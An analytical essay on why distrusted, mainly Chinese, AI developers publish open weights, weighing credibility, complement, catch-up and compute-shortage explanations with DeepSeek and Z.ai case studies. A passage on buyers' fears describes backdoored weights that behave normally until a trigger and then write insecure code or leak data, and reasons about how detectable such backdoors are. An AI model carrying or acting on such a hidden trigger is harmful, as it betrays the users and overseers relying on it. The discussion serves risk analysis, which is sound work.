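# Open-Weight Release by Distrusted AI Developers: Credibility, Commercial Motives and the Spread of Capability

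## How open weights could win over a buyer who distrusts the developer

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model answers questions or writes code well. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to whatever a user types. The developer can keep the file on its own servers and sell access, or publish it for anyone to download. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model.

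Chinese firms have led open-weight release since January 2025, when DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1. By December of that year, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) counted 22 open models from five Chinese laboratories that ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Many of the foreign companies and governments that might use these models are wary of China. A distrusted developer is one that important buyers or governments avoid because of its home country. The term describes their belief and does not imply proven misconduct.

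Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, put the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million, which raises the question of why firms give such models away. Under the credibility explanation, firms open their weights because buyers would otherwise not trust them enough to use the model. Under the complement explanation, firms make models free to raise demand for something else they sell, such as cloud computing. Both explanations can be true of the same firm, which is part of why the argument has been hard to settle.

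### Where the model runs

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. Customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. If the developer runs or rents the servers that handle the requests, the API is called first-party, and those servers receive every request, including any confidential material in it.

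Published weights add two more routes. In third-party hosting, a company other than the developer runs the model on its own machines and sells access. In self-hosting, users run the model on computers they own or rent. Self-hosting is easy for small models and hard for the largest. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running it takes a rack of specialised chips. Most companies that want a model of this size without dealing with its developer will need a third-party host.

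Open weights fall short of open source in the traditional sense, because developers usually keep back the training data and much of the code. Outsiders can run and alter the model but, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, they cannot rebuild it from scratch. A suspicious buyer can therefore check the finished model but little of how the developer made it.

### What the buyer is afraid of

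Distrust of a foreign developer bundles together at least four separate worries, and publishing the weights deals with them very unevenly.

The most familiar worry is that data will reach the developer's government. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how this could happen with Chinese services: the company controls what users send it, the data may physically travel to China, and officials or competitors may get it by legal or extralegal means. Self-hosting prevents this, because the weights are only a file and no data goes back to the developer unless other software sends it. Using a domestic third-party host prevents it too, but the buyer then has to trust the host with the prompts. The worry remains for anyone who runs an open model on a Chinese cloud, or who uses the developer's own app because it is easier, as Meinhardt and colleagues expect many people to do.

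A buyer may also fear losing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what AI independence can mean for countries without a leading laboratory, distinguishes depending on a service that foreigners operate from having a file that can be run under national control. A service can be withdrawn within days. In June 2026 a US export directive led the American company Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, and customers who bought them through big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. A domestic reseller of a closed model therefore gives no protection, whereas a domestic host of open weights can keep serving its own copy without anyone's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic facility serving open or licensed models to sensitive users would cost a government tens to low hundreds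 of millions of dollars, compared with billions for training at the frontier.

That protection covers only the version the buyer has already downloaded. The developer or its government can withhold later versions, leaving the buyer with a model that becomes outdated. The buyer's own government can regulate which foreign models its companies may run, and then, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, both the foreign service and the fallback may depend on the same jurisdiction. They advise keeping lawfully obtained copies, and the machines to run them, rather than relying on a download site to stay up. Buyers also take on more work with open weights. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the welfare effects of open release, businesses on a supervised API get updates and safety controls from the provider, while businesses on open weights handle deployment and maintenance themselves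 and decide when to change versions.

The third worry is that the weights themselves produce behaviour the buyer does not want, some of it hidden. Slant is the more visible kind. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building AI search tools without foreign dependencies, gives the example of a Chinese model that may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. A buyer can notice this and correct it with further training. A backdoor is worse, because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger known only to whoever planted it, and then does something harmful, such as writing code with a security hole. *Project Greenhouse* also points out that when retraining fixes the behaviours someone thought to test, this does not show that the others are gone. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues knew of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. This is some reassurance,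 but the record would look much the same if backdoors were hard to find.

Downloading the weights does little by itself to reduce the worry about hidden behaviour, because a host in Frankfurt or Virginia serves the same weights as the developer's API. But it lets the buyer test the model for as long as it likes, retrain it, or confine it to a machine with no route to the internet. Confinement matters because a model with hidden behaviour that works as an agent, with passwords and network access, could in principle leak data even from inside the buyer's own building.

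Finally, a buyer may face trouble simply for being associated with the developer. A customer may object to a Chinese model in the product, a procurement officer may reject the bidder, or a new law may complicate the arrangement. Open weights let a domestic host run the model, which solves the legal problem if regulators attach the risk to whoever operates it, but not if they attach it to whoever trained it. This question is still disputed. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, writing to the US government for 179 founders and member companies, accepted stricter rules for models that a firm in an adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or remotely operates. It argued that American companies hosting or adapting public weights at home should be exempt unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continues. That is a lobby's proposal, and a buyer who relies on it to sign a five-year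 contract is taking a risk.

Lerner and Tirole (2002) noted in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that users of open-source software worry more about quality when there is no vendor to hold liable. A third-party host of an open-weight model can fill part of that gap by guaranteeing uptime and confidentiality in a contract, because it controls both. It has much less basis for promising anything about weights that another company trained.

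### Commitment and signal

Open release addresses the buyer's worries about data and access because it is a commitment, a step that removes the developer's power to do those kinds of harm. The buyer does not need to trust DeepSeek to know that it cannot read prompts on a server it has no connection to. A signal of good intent is weaker because it leaves the developer with that power and gives the buyer only some reason to think the developer will not abuse it.

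Releasing weights is a strong commitment because it is irreversible. Özcan and colleagues, who worry about misuse, stress that nobody can recall weights once they are public, and that users can remove the safeguards. For a customer who fears being cut off, the fact that weights can't be recalled is the main attraction. Partial commitments are less persuasive. Lerner and Tirole describe how Netscape, the early browser company, published part of its browser code in 1998 but at first insisted on a right to take the open project's code back into its proprietary products. Outside programmers saw this as a sign of questionable commitment, and the final licence dropped the right.

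Economists studied a similar strategy, called second sourcing, well before software companies took it up. A firm with a new product licenses a competitor to make it too, so that customers have another supplier. Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, modelled buyers who care about price and quality but whose contracts can fix only the price. A lone supplier cannot credibly promise good quality, because it has no reason to deliver once it has the market to itself. Licensed rivals force it to compete on quality, so buyers believe the promise and demand grows, possibly by enough to make up for the business the licensor loses to them. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, modelled customers who must spend heavily to adopt a product. Those who foresee that the seller can raise its price afterwards hold back, so a monopolist can do better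 by committing in advance to later competition. When set-up costs are small, it can usually earn as much without the commitment.

AI models carry set-up costs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company that builds on one family of models learns its strengths and failure modes, and how some of this knowledge is useless for any other family. The logic of second sourcing therefore carries over fairly well. Third-party hosts are second sources, and a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has in effect licensed all of them at once. The exception is that all the hosts serve the same parameters. They can compete on price, speed, uptime and privacy, but their competition does nothing about what the developer put into the model.

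For hidden behaviour, then, open weights could reassure a buyer only as a signal. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), where employers cannot observe an applicant's productivity, education works as a signal only because it costs more productive workers less. In the paper's example, less productive workers produce 1 and more productive workers produce 2, and education changes neither. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive worker *y* and the more productive one *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Qualifying raises either worker's wage by 1, so the less productive worker stays out if *y*\* is more than 1, while the more productive worker, whose cost is *y*\*/2, qualifies if *y*\* is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If education cost both the same, both would make the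 same choice, and employers could not use it to tell them apart.

Spence also distinguishes signals, which people can choose, from indices, which are observable traits they cannot change. A developer's nationality is nearly an index. Publishing weights is a choice, so it can be a signal, but it helps a buyer tell an honest developer from a malicious one only if the malicious one has more to lose by publishing.

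Publishing a model's weights can show a distrustful buyer that the developer is honest if someone is likely to find any planted backdoor. Suppose, for illustration, that a reputation for honesty is worth 15 to any developer and publishing costs 10 in lost API sales. An honest developer publishes and comes out 5 ahead. A developer that has planted a backdoor expects to gain another 5 from using it, but would lose 100 if it were discovered. Its expected gain is 10 minus 100 times the chance of discovery, so it publishes only if that chance is below one in ten. If the chance is one in fifty, it expects to gain 8 and publishes too, so the buyer can't tell the two developers apart. Open release may also make a backdoor more valuable, because it puts the model inside organisations that would never have used the API. The signalling argument therefore depends on how well the available tests detect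 backdoors, and those tests have serious limits.

Open weights are a much better signal of a developer's skill than of its trustworthiness. Outsiders can run the model on problems of their own choosing, and a weak developer has nothing to gain by inviting that. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at the Chinese laboratories regard open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community, but that is credibility for competence. Spence remarked that the same trait may be informative for some jobs and useless for others, and people easily miss that distinction when they talk about open release "building trust".

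### A worked example

Suppose a buyer has a job worth 100 to it and three ways of getting it done. The numbers here are invented, and each expected loss below is the damage from a feared event multiplied by the buyer's own estimate of its probability. For example, a 6% chance of damage worth 1,000 is an expected loss of 60.

| Option | Price | Expected losses | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
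| Distrusted developer's own API | 10 | 60 (data), 20 (cut-off), 15 (hidden behaviour) | −5 |
| Trusted closed API | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| The distrusted developer's open weights on a domestic host | 20 | 15 (hidden behaviour) | 65 |

The buyer turns down the distrusted API although it costs a fifth as much as the trusted one. Cutting the price would not help, since even at zero the buyer would be left with only 5. Once the weights are public, the same model becomes the best choice by a margin of 20, even though the buyer's opinion of the developer has not changed.

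A price gap of five to one is realistic for some Chinese models. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that running one standard set of tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $3,753 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The open model keeps its advantage as long as the expected loss from hidden behaviour stays below 35. Above that, the buyer goes back to the trusted closed API. Any embarrassment or legal risk from being associated with the developer counts towards the same limit, so a buyer who puts hidden behaviour at 15 and association at 20 is indifferent. The limit also falls as the open model gets more expensive. Kimi K3 cost $2,437 on the same tests, only 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Taboga describes it as a near-frontier model priced like one. With a saving of about that size, the domestic host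 in the example would charge 35, and the buyer would leave once the expected loss from hidden behaviour exceeded 20.

If the developer could remove the data worry alone, for instance by running its API on servers in the buyer's country whose data it truly could not read, the API would leave the buyer 55 and beat the trusted competitor without an open release. But the buyer would have to believe that the developer could not read the data, and it distrusts the developer. A buyer with no fears keeps 90 from the API at a price of 10 and 80 from the domestic host, so it has no use for the commitment. If every customer were like that, credibility would be no reason for the developer to publish its weights.

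In the middle row, the host collects 20 and the developer gets nothing. The developer hasn't lost this sale, since the buyer was never going to use its API. But it may well lose others, because anyone can now rent chips and serve the model, and Taboga notes that the price of serving an open model is bounded by what those chips cost. Customers who were happy to pay the developer a margin no longer have to.

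So the credibility explanation accounts for why buyers accept the model, but not for why the developer, which needs revenue, would want them to. The developer could charge hosts a fee. In the example, a host could pass on a charge of up to 20 before the buyer went back to the closed API. Such a fee is compatible with the commitment if the developer cannot later raise it at will or revoke the licence. Otherwise, the buyer would again worry about being cut off. The developer could also offer paid support, sell a stronger version to customers won over by the free one, or attract investors who value wide use. It may also have something else to sell altogether.

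### Four explanations for giving a model away

The complement explanation is that a company gives one product away to sell more of another. Its best-known statement is the programmer Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002), published on Joel on Software. Two products are complements if people usually buy them together, such as cars and petrol. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company therefore wants its complements to be as cheap as possible, which means having many sellers offer interchangeable versions. Spolsky's advice was that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". IBM documented the interfaces of its personal computer so that other firms would make cheap add-in cards. Microsoft refused to sell IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system so that it could also license the system to makers of IBM-compatible machines, and it sold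 a great many copies with cheap PCs. Netscape gave away browsers to sell servers. *Laws of Tech*, an online collection of examples, suggests that Spolsky probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 business book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

Lerner and Tirole turn the advice into two conditions. Releasing a product must raise the firm's profit on the complement, and that gain must exceed the profit the firm gives up on the product itself. These conditions are probably the most useful way to see how the credibility and complement explanations relate. Distrust matters for the second condition, because a developer whose API foreigners refuse to buy gives up little profit abroad by publishing its weights. The developer still needs a complement whose added profit exceeds that loss.

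Lerner and Tirole point out that firms that subsidise open software do not capture all of the benefit, because their competitors sell complements too. If a cloud company publishes a model, for example, every other cloud can host it. The strategy makes most sense for a firm with a large share of the complementary market, or with a licence that keeps competitors out. Spolsky conceded that Netscape's managers may not have had a strategy at all. He also thought Sun Microsystems was undermining itself by promoting both free software and interchangeable hardware, which left it without a scarce product to sell.

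Investors appear to have applied similar reasoning in July 2026. Taboga compared share prices over the days around the announcement of Kimi K3. Z.ai, listed under its former name Zhipu AI, fell 35.1%, and MiniMax, another Chinese company that earns most of its revenue from its models, fell 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish strong open models but have cloud, shopping and messaging businesses, lost about 1% each. Taboga makes no causal claim, and company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran came in the same days. Still, this pattern would be expected if a free or cheap model hurts firms with little else to sell.

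Kotasthane and colleagues describe a more aggressive version of the strategy that targets a competitor's main product. An open model that is good enough for most uses lowers what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge, which shrinks their budgets for the next generation of models. They also discuss national prestige and cheap state-directed capital as motives, and Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, groups the commercial reasons for opening models under the term "strategic market openness". These motives mostly reinforce the ones already described, and none of them depends on a buyer's distrust.

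The catch-up explanation competes with the credibility one. It holds that firms open their weights to win attention while they are behind, and close them once they lead. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, stated it bluntly in a March 2024 interview that Kotasthane and colleagues quote. He said open release would very likely be irrational for a firm with a leading model, but laggards might do it to stir things up, since their unreleased models have no value anyway. His company's models were closed at the time. Lerner and Tirole had reached much the same view about software firms two decades earlier, arguing that the temptation to open is strongest for a company too small to compete in its market or about to disappear from it. Chinese firms are both behind and distrusted, so the two explanations often fit the same release. Distinguishing them requires cases where a firm is trusted but behind,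 or distrusted but leading.

A firm that closes its models has not necessarily caught up with its rivals. Xu and colleagues analyse a theoretical model in which a developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, knowing that a competitor will arrive later and that openness also makes the competitor's model easier to adopt. When customers learn little that is specific to the developer's models, the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that they will leave. When they learn more, keeping them becomes profitable, so the developer restricts openness to make leaving harder. When they learn a great deal, their experience discourages them from leaving, so the developer cuts the fee and opens up again, though not completely. Openness therefore falls and then rises as this learning increases, with no change in who has the best model. The result depends on the paper's assumptions,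 but it means that a switch to closed models is weaker evidence of catching up than it looks.

According to the compute-shortage explanation, firms open weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. Training takes a fixed number of chips for some weeks, but serving takes more computing with every added user, and a mass-market product can need ten to a hundred times as many chips as were used to train it. American export controls limit Chinese access to advanced chips, so Chinese laboratories may publish their models to let others do the serving.

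Kotasthane and colleagues think the shortage explanation is mostly wrong. They cite reports of idle serving capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and they point out that Alibaba, which has the largest cloud in China, is the country's most prolific open releaser, while some smaller firms with few chips tried to keep their models closed. Meta opened its models without facing export controls. These are good objections to shortage as a general cause, but they are weaker against the claim that it influences a particular start-up. Taboga records that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3 came out because demand exceeded what it could serve, and spare machines at other companies don't help much if the start-up cannot afford them. Still, shortage alone doesn't explain opening, since a firm with too many customers for its chips could raise its price instead. Opening makes sense for such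 a firm mainly if it can collect something from the hosts that take the overflow.

One release can fit all four explanations, so the evidence that separates them comes from the choices firms make and how they behave when their circumstances change. A trusted firm gains little from a commitment, so one of the other three explanations must account for its open releases. A firm that opens a modest model and keeps its best one for its own cloud appears to be a seller of complements. This strategy makes little sense abroad under the credibility explanation, because wary foreign buyers will refuse to use the model the firm withholds.

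| Explanation | Who opens | Does the best model come out? | Licence terms for rival hosts | When the firm closes again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Firms that important buyers distrust | Yes, if the firm wants distrustful buyers to use it | Independent hosts in the buyers' countries may serve it; a fixed fee is possible, a right to revoke is not | Buyers come to trust the firm's own service, or refuse the download as well |
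| Complement | Firms with a large cloud, chip, device or app business | Only if the other business needs it; a good second-best may be enough | Free for users; limits on rival clouds if they start to take the hosting business | Selling the model earns more than the extra sales it brings elsewhere |
| Catch-up | Firms behind the leaders, trusted or not | Yes, while the firm is behind | Loose at first, tighter as the firm gains ground | It takes the lead |
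| Compute shortage | Firms with more demand than chips | Yes, especially models that are expensive to serve | Hosts are welcome, preferably for a share of revenue | It gets enough chips to serve users itself |

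## DeepSeek: restricted as an app, adopted as a download

DeepSeek is close to a natural experiment for testing the credibility explanation. Since January 2025, buyers have been able to get the same model from the Chinese company's servers or from someone else's, so comparing the two channels should show how much business DeepSeek loses because its servers are Chinese.

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 20 January 2025. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model without paying DeepSeek. The company also ran R1 itself, in a free app and through an API that charged $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million of output. (A token is usually a word or part of one.) According to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the output price was more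 than 90% lower than that of OpenAI's o1, then the leading model of this type.

Governments moved against the app within days. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan told its public agencies not to use the service, Texas banned it from state-issued devices, and Australia ordered it off federal government systems on 4 February. Later that month, DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores at the request of the country's privacy regulator, and restored it in late April. Regulators were worried about a Chinese company handling sensitive user data, GZERO Media reported. Their orders applied to the service that DeepSeek ran. In July 2025, the Czech cybersecurity agency warned public bodies against DeepSeek's products but explicitly exempted its open models if they ran locally and had no contact with the company's servers.

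In the same weeks, American companies were putting R1 on their own machines. Microsoft added it to its Azure cloud on 29 January, and Amazon followed a day later. Perplexity, an AI search company, ran it in Western data centres and in February published a retrained version that answered questions about Chinese politics that the original avoided. Victor's *DeepSeek Attracts Surge of Business Users* described businesses as eager to use R1 barely a week after its release. While Azure was selling R1 to customers, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the company did not let employees use the DeepSeek app, because data might end up in China and Chinese propaganda might colour the answers.

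A buyer in Microsoft's position, or under one of the government orders, was allowed to use the model only through the published weights, which fits the credibility explanation. Most companies in 2025 had no such rule and could choose either the weights or DeepSeek's own service.

### Slow service or distrust

Zhou and colleagues found that by July 2025 DeepSeek's app had lost part of the market share it gained in January, and visits to its website had fallen while its rivals grew. Over the same period, use of R1 and V3, the general-purpose model underlying R1, rose nearly twentyfold on third-party hosts. The share of tokens from DeepSeek's own servers fell every month.

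The hosting figures came from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach many models and hosts through one account. Its data exclude companies that buy directly from DeepSeek or Azure, and its users are more likely than most to shop around. The twentyfold rise also started from a low base, since few hosts had much DeepSeek traffic before R1 made the company famous. Despite these limits, the direction of the shift is clear enough.

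Zhou and colleagues blame DeepSeek's service, though distrust is the more obvious explanation. A host's chips process users' requests in batches, and larger batches lower the cost of each token but make users wait longer. DeepSeek used very large batches, so users waited many seconds for the first token and then got about 25 tokens a second. DeepSeek also limited R1's context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, to 64,000 tokens, which is too small for much programming work.

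Other hosts made different choices with the same weights. Zhou and colleagues compared their offers in May 2025 using a blended price that assumes three input tokens for every output token. At DeepSeek's list prices, this is (3 × $0.55 + $2.19) ÷ 4, or $0.96 per million tokens.

| Host of R1, May 2025 | Blended price per million tokens | Difference from DeepSeek's own service |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda, Nebius | about the same as DeepSeek's | more than 2.5 times the context window |
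| Microsoft Azure | 2.5 times DeepSeek's, so about $2.40 | first token 25 seconds sooner |
| Parasail, Friendli | $2 to $4 | almost no wait |

Even buyers with no opinion about China had good reason to leave DeepSeek for Lambda or Nebius, which cost no more, so distrust isn't needed to explain the fall in DeepSeek's share. The timing also fits poor service slightly better than distrust. Most of the restrictions came in the first few weeks, but DeepSeek's share fell month after month as other hosts improved. By July, nearly all the other hosts running the May update of R1 started their answers within five seconds. The timing is weak evidence, though, because large companies can take months to decide on a policy about a new supplier.

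Few buyers in China avoid DeepSeek for being Chinese, which makes the country a useful comparison. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the last three months of 2025 from AI Ping, a Chinese platform that passes requests to competing hosts. Of the platform's 29 providers, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Listed prices for many models were close to the developer's own, but speed varied considerably. Routing requests for DeepSeek's V3.2 among the available hosts raised average throughput by about 90% compared with going to DeepSeek directly. The researchers work for the platform, which has an interest in this result, and they did not measure how much traffic had left DeepSeek. Even so, China has a large third-party market for DeepSeek's models where faster service is available, and distrust of China can hardly explain it.

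None of this shows that American buyers in 2025 were relaxed about DeepSeek, because a company that moves to a Western host for speed never has to decide whether to trust the Chinese one.

### What a premium for American hosting would prove

Prices might separate the two motives. If companies pay more for R1 from an American host than DeepSeek charges, the difference could measure what they will pay to keep their data out of China. Azure charged about $1.44 more per million tokens than DeepSeek, but it also answered 25 seconds sooner, and many of its customers already had a contract with it. Of four other hosts in the table, none of them Chinese, Lambda and Nebius matched DeepSeek's price, while Parasail and Friendli charged two to four times as much for near-instant replies. Buyers were therefore willing to pay a dollar or more extra per million tokens for reasons unrelated to the host's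 nationality, and speed could account for all of Azure's premium.

The absence of a premium would prove just as little. Lambda and Nebius charged the same as DeepSeek, so a buyer could avoid Chinese servers at no extra cost, no matter how frightened it was. The buyer in the worked example paid a domestic host 20 but would have paid up to 40, and nobody could have known that from the price alone.

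A premium would be good evidence of distrust if the hosts had the same speed, context window, accuracy and reliability, and if buyers sent traffic to the more expensive ones. A posted price alone shows only what the host is asking, which may reflect its costs. Electricity, for example, is cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States (Fortune, 2026).

Finding hosts that match is hard because the same weights can produce better answers on one host than on another. Some hosts round the parameters to fewer bits to save memory, which can make the model less accurate. Hosts also differ in their software and in how they handle heavy demand. Li and colleagues do not assume that every host using a model's name runs the same file.

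*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared competing hosts of six open models by sending them test questions, fixing the host for each request. On short tests of classification and maths, all seven hosts of DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 100%, although the most expensive charged 2.3 times as much as the cheapest and the slowest took up to 68 times as long as the fastest. These questions were too easy for V3.1 to reveal much about its hosts. With Llama 3.3, a weaker model from Meta, scores on the maths test ranged from 40% to 75% depending on the host. In larger tests, one Llama 3.3 host scored almost normally on general knowledge but collapsed on problems that needed several steps of reasoning.

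Paying more did not help with this. He and colleagues ranked hosts by price and by performance and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.05 for accuracy, 0 for availability and −0.61 for delay. The correlation for delay was negative in all 21 combinations of model and task, so more expensive hosts consistently tended to be faster. These figures cover six models and one marketplace, but they suggest that an American host's premium mainly pays for speed.

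They also mean extra work for a company that leaves DeepSeek's servers over trust. DeepSeek no longer receives its prompts, but the company now has to check that the new host serves the model properly. In 5 of the 18 combinations on the short tests, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best one. A buyer who tested first and then took the cheapest good host typically saved about half compared with the most expensive one. The test results don't stay valid for long, however. When He and colleagues repeated the test 13 days later, the best choice had changed in 4 of 17 cases, mostly because hosts had become unavailable or recovered.

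### American firms that pay DeepSeek directly

In 2026 some American companies went back to DeepSeek's own service. *Top SaaS Vendors on Ramp (June 2026)* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had topped the monthly list of trending vendors published by Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and bill payment. The list ranks suppliers by first-time purchases. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, had expected companies to look for cheaper models but not to choose this one. He stressed that they were paying DeepSeek directly, and so sending it their data, rather than just running its weights themselves. About 0.3% of businesses had paid DeepSeek during the excitement of early 2025, and the share had then dropped to 0.1%. Kharazian warned against reading too much into its return, given the security and competitive risks.

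The return has lasted longer than he implied it would. Ramp (2026) puts DeepSeek's share of businesses at 0.2% in August and 0.3% in September, or roughly 250 companies in a sample of more than 85,000. Allowing for rounding, the September rise was between about 40 and 130 companies.

Price is the likely attraction. DeepSeek released V4 at the end of April, and The Decoder (2026) judged that the gap between it and the best Western models was much smaller in performance than in price. In July, according to Fortune, a million tokens of output cost about $0.87 from V4-Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable. The buyer in the worked example would have refused DeepSeek's API even if it were free. Some real buyers evidently expect much smaller losses, perhaps because they send DeepSeek only work that contains nothing sensitive.

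This counts against any version of the credibility explanation in which American companies won't use a Chinese service. Most of them still make little or no use of it, though. In September, 43.8% of businesses in the sample paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI.

Third-party hosting was growing too. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) tracks platforms that give access to many models, including Chinese and other open ones. The share of AI-buying businesses that used such a platform rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put it at 6.4% in August, or 3.6% of all businesses. Many times more companies therefore paid a platform than paid DeepSeek. That ratio does not compare DeepSeek's two channels, because the platforms also sell closed models and other developers' open models. Ramp calls the platforms an imperfect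 proxy.

In June, the platforms' median customer spent $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business, and 96.4% of the platforms' customers also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They seem to use cheap models alongside expensive ones from suppliers they already trust, so they can keep sensitive work away from suppliers they are unsure about.

Ramp's customers are more inclined to buy technology than American businesses generally. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) estimated that 50.4% of businesses paid for AI, while the government's survey figure was 18.9%. The index counts a business that spent five dollars the same as one that spent five million. It also misses free accounts and employees' personal ones, which probably hides a good deal of DeepSeek use, since the app is free. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on Azure pays Microsoft, and one that runs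 them on its own computers pays nobody for the model. The index can therefore track whether firms have started paying DeepSeek, but it is nearly useless for counting those that adopted the download.

### Why Liang Wenfeng says he publishes

Buyers' behaviour can show whether open weights led them to use DeepSeek's models despite their distrust, but not whether the company published the weights for that purpose. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He argued that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage when the technology is changing this fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to innovate, that publishing lost the company nothing, and that engineers enjoyed seeing others follow their work. The Asia Business Daily's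 *Stop Fare Evasion Now* quotes him from the same period calling open source "more of a cultural act than a commercial one" and saying it would earn the company respect and make people want to work there.

None of these reasons depends on foreign buyers fearing China, and the respect he means is for skill. The dates also count against distrust as the original motive, because DeepSeek had been publishing weights since late 2023, more than a year before governments began restricting its app. Suspicion of Chinese technology is much older than DeepSeek, however. A founder also has little reason to tell an interviewer that he gives his product away because nobody abroad would otherwise use it, so his silence on the point is weaker evidence than the dates.

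Liang's later views come from a less reliable source, a transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors that began circulating in China in July 2026. The Low Down (2026), which translated part of it, cautions that Liang has not confirmed the recording. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, also points to a remark about "not open-sourcing" that contradicts several others and may be a transcription error. The leak still affected DeepSeek, which told prospective investors days after the remarks spread that it was suspending its second fundraising round (Fortune, 2026).

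According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and that this was compatible with making money. He ranks profit below reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. In the transcript, he also extends his 2024 point about temporary advantages to the market as a whole. Model companies differ only in time and cost, he says, so none will make extraordinary profits, and those that control their costs will earn a little more. A company that believes this gives up less by publishing a model, since it never expected to be able to charge much for one that only it had.

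DeepSeek sells its models as a service. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that most revenue comes from business customers, and since the licence lets anyone run the weights for free, those customers must be paying for the API. Nolan (2026), citing The Information in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, estimates DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million, about ten times its revenue for the whole of 2025. It still lost 715 million yuan. In the ChinaTalk transcript, Liang hopes for a few hundred million dollars from business customers this year, but at the pace of those seven months DeepSeek would bring in about $120 million from all sources.

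By these accounts, his claim that publishing costs nothing was nearly true in 2025, because DeepSeek had so little revenue to lose. ChinaTalk repeats DeepSeek's February 2025 estimate that R1 earned $562,027 a day, but that figure was theoretical and charged all usage, including the free app, at R1's full price. Actual revenue for the whole year was around $7 million, less than two weeks' worth at the estimated rate. By 2026 the API was keeping 82.9% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, so DeepSeek loses substantial profit when customers who would have paid for its API go to another host. It has no big cloud business to make up the difference, so the complement explanation doesn't fit it well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the company gains because other firms' computers spread its models while it keeps its own scarce chips for research. Moonshot's agreements with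 hosts are a better test of that idea.

The new investment has not ended DeepSeek's open releases so far. GZERO Media reported in March 2025 that Liang was reluctant to take outside money that might change the policy. According to The Low Down, he accepted it in May 2026, in a 50 billion yuan round, but put up 40% himself. In the transcript, Liang says that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put everything into selling its API, which he thinks could support a listed company. That could change his calculation about openness, because every host serving DeepSeek's weights would then be competing for the company's main source of income.

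## Z.ai: a sanctioned developer that says it opened to be accepted

Zixuan Li, a manager at Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, has openly cited foreign distrust as a reason to publish model weights, which Liang did not do when explaining DeepSeek's releases. Li runs Z.ai's overseas API business, which sells access to its GLM series of models. In late 2025 the hosts of the ChinaTalk podcast asked him why so many Chinese developers publish their weights. According to the transcript, *The Z.ai Playbook*, he answered that "as a Chinese company, we need to really be open to get accepted". He said American companies would not use the API but might run the model on Fireworks or Groq, two American hosts, or on their own chips.

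One of the hosts, Nathan Lambert, had seen the same thing as a buyer. The American research institute where he works could not sign up for a Chinese company's API, yet he trains his own models partly on the outputs of several Chinese ones. Li's testimony is very direct evidence for the credibility explanation. He negotiates with American hosting companies and sells the API himself, so he hears the refusals first-hand. He also had little to gain by telling an American audience that its companies were turning his product down.

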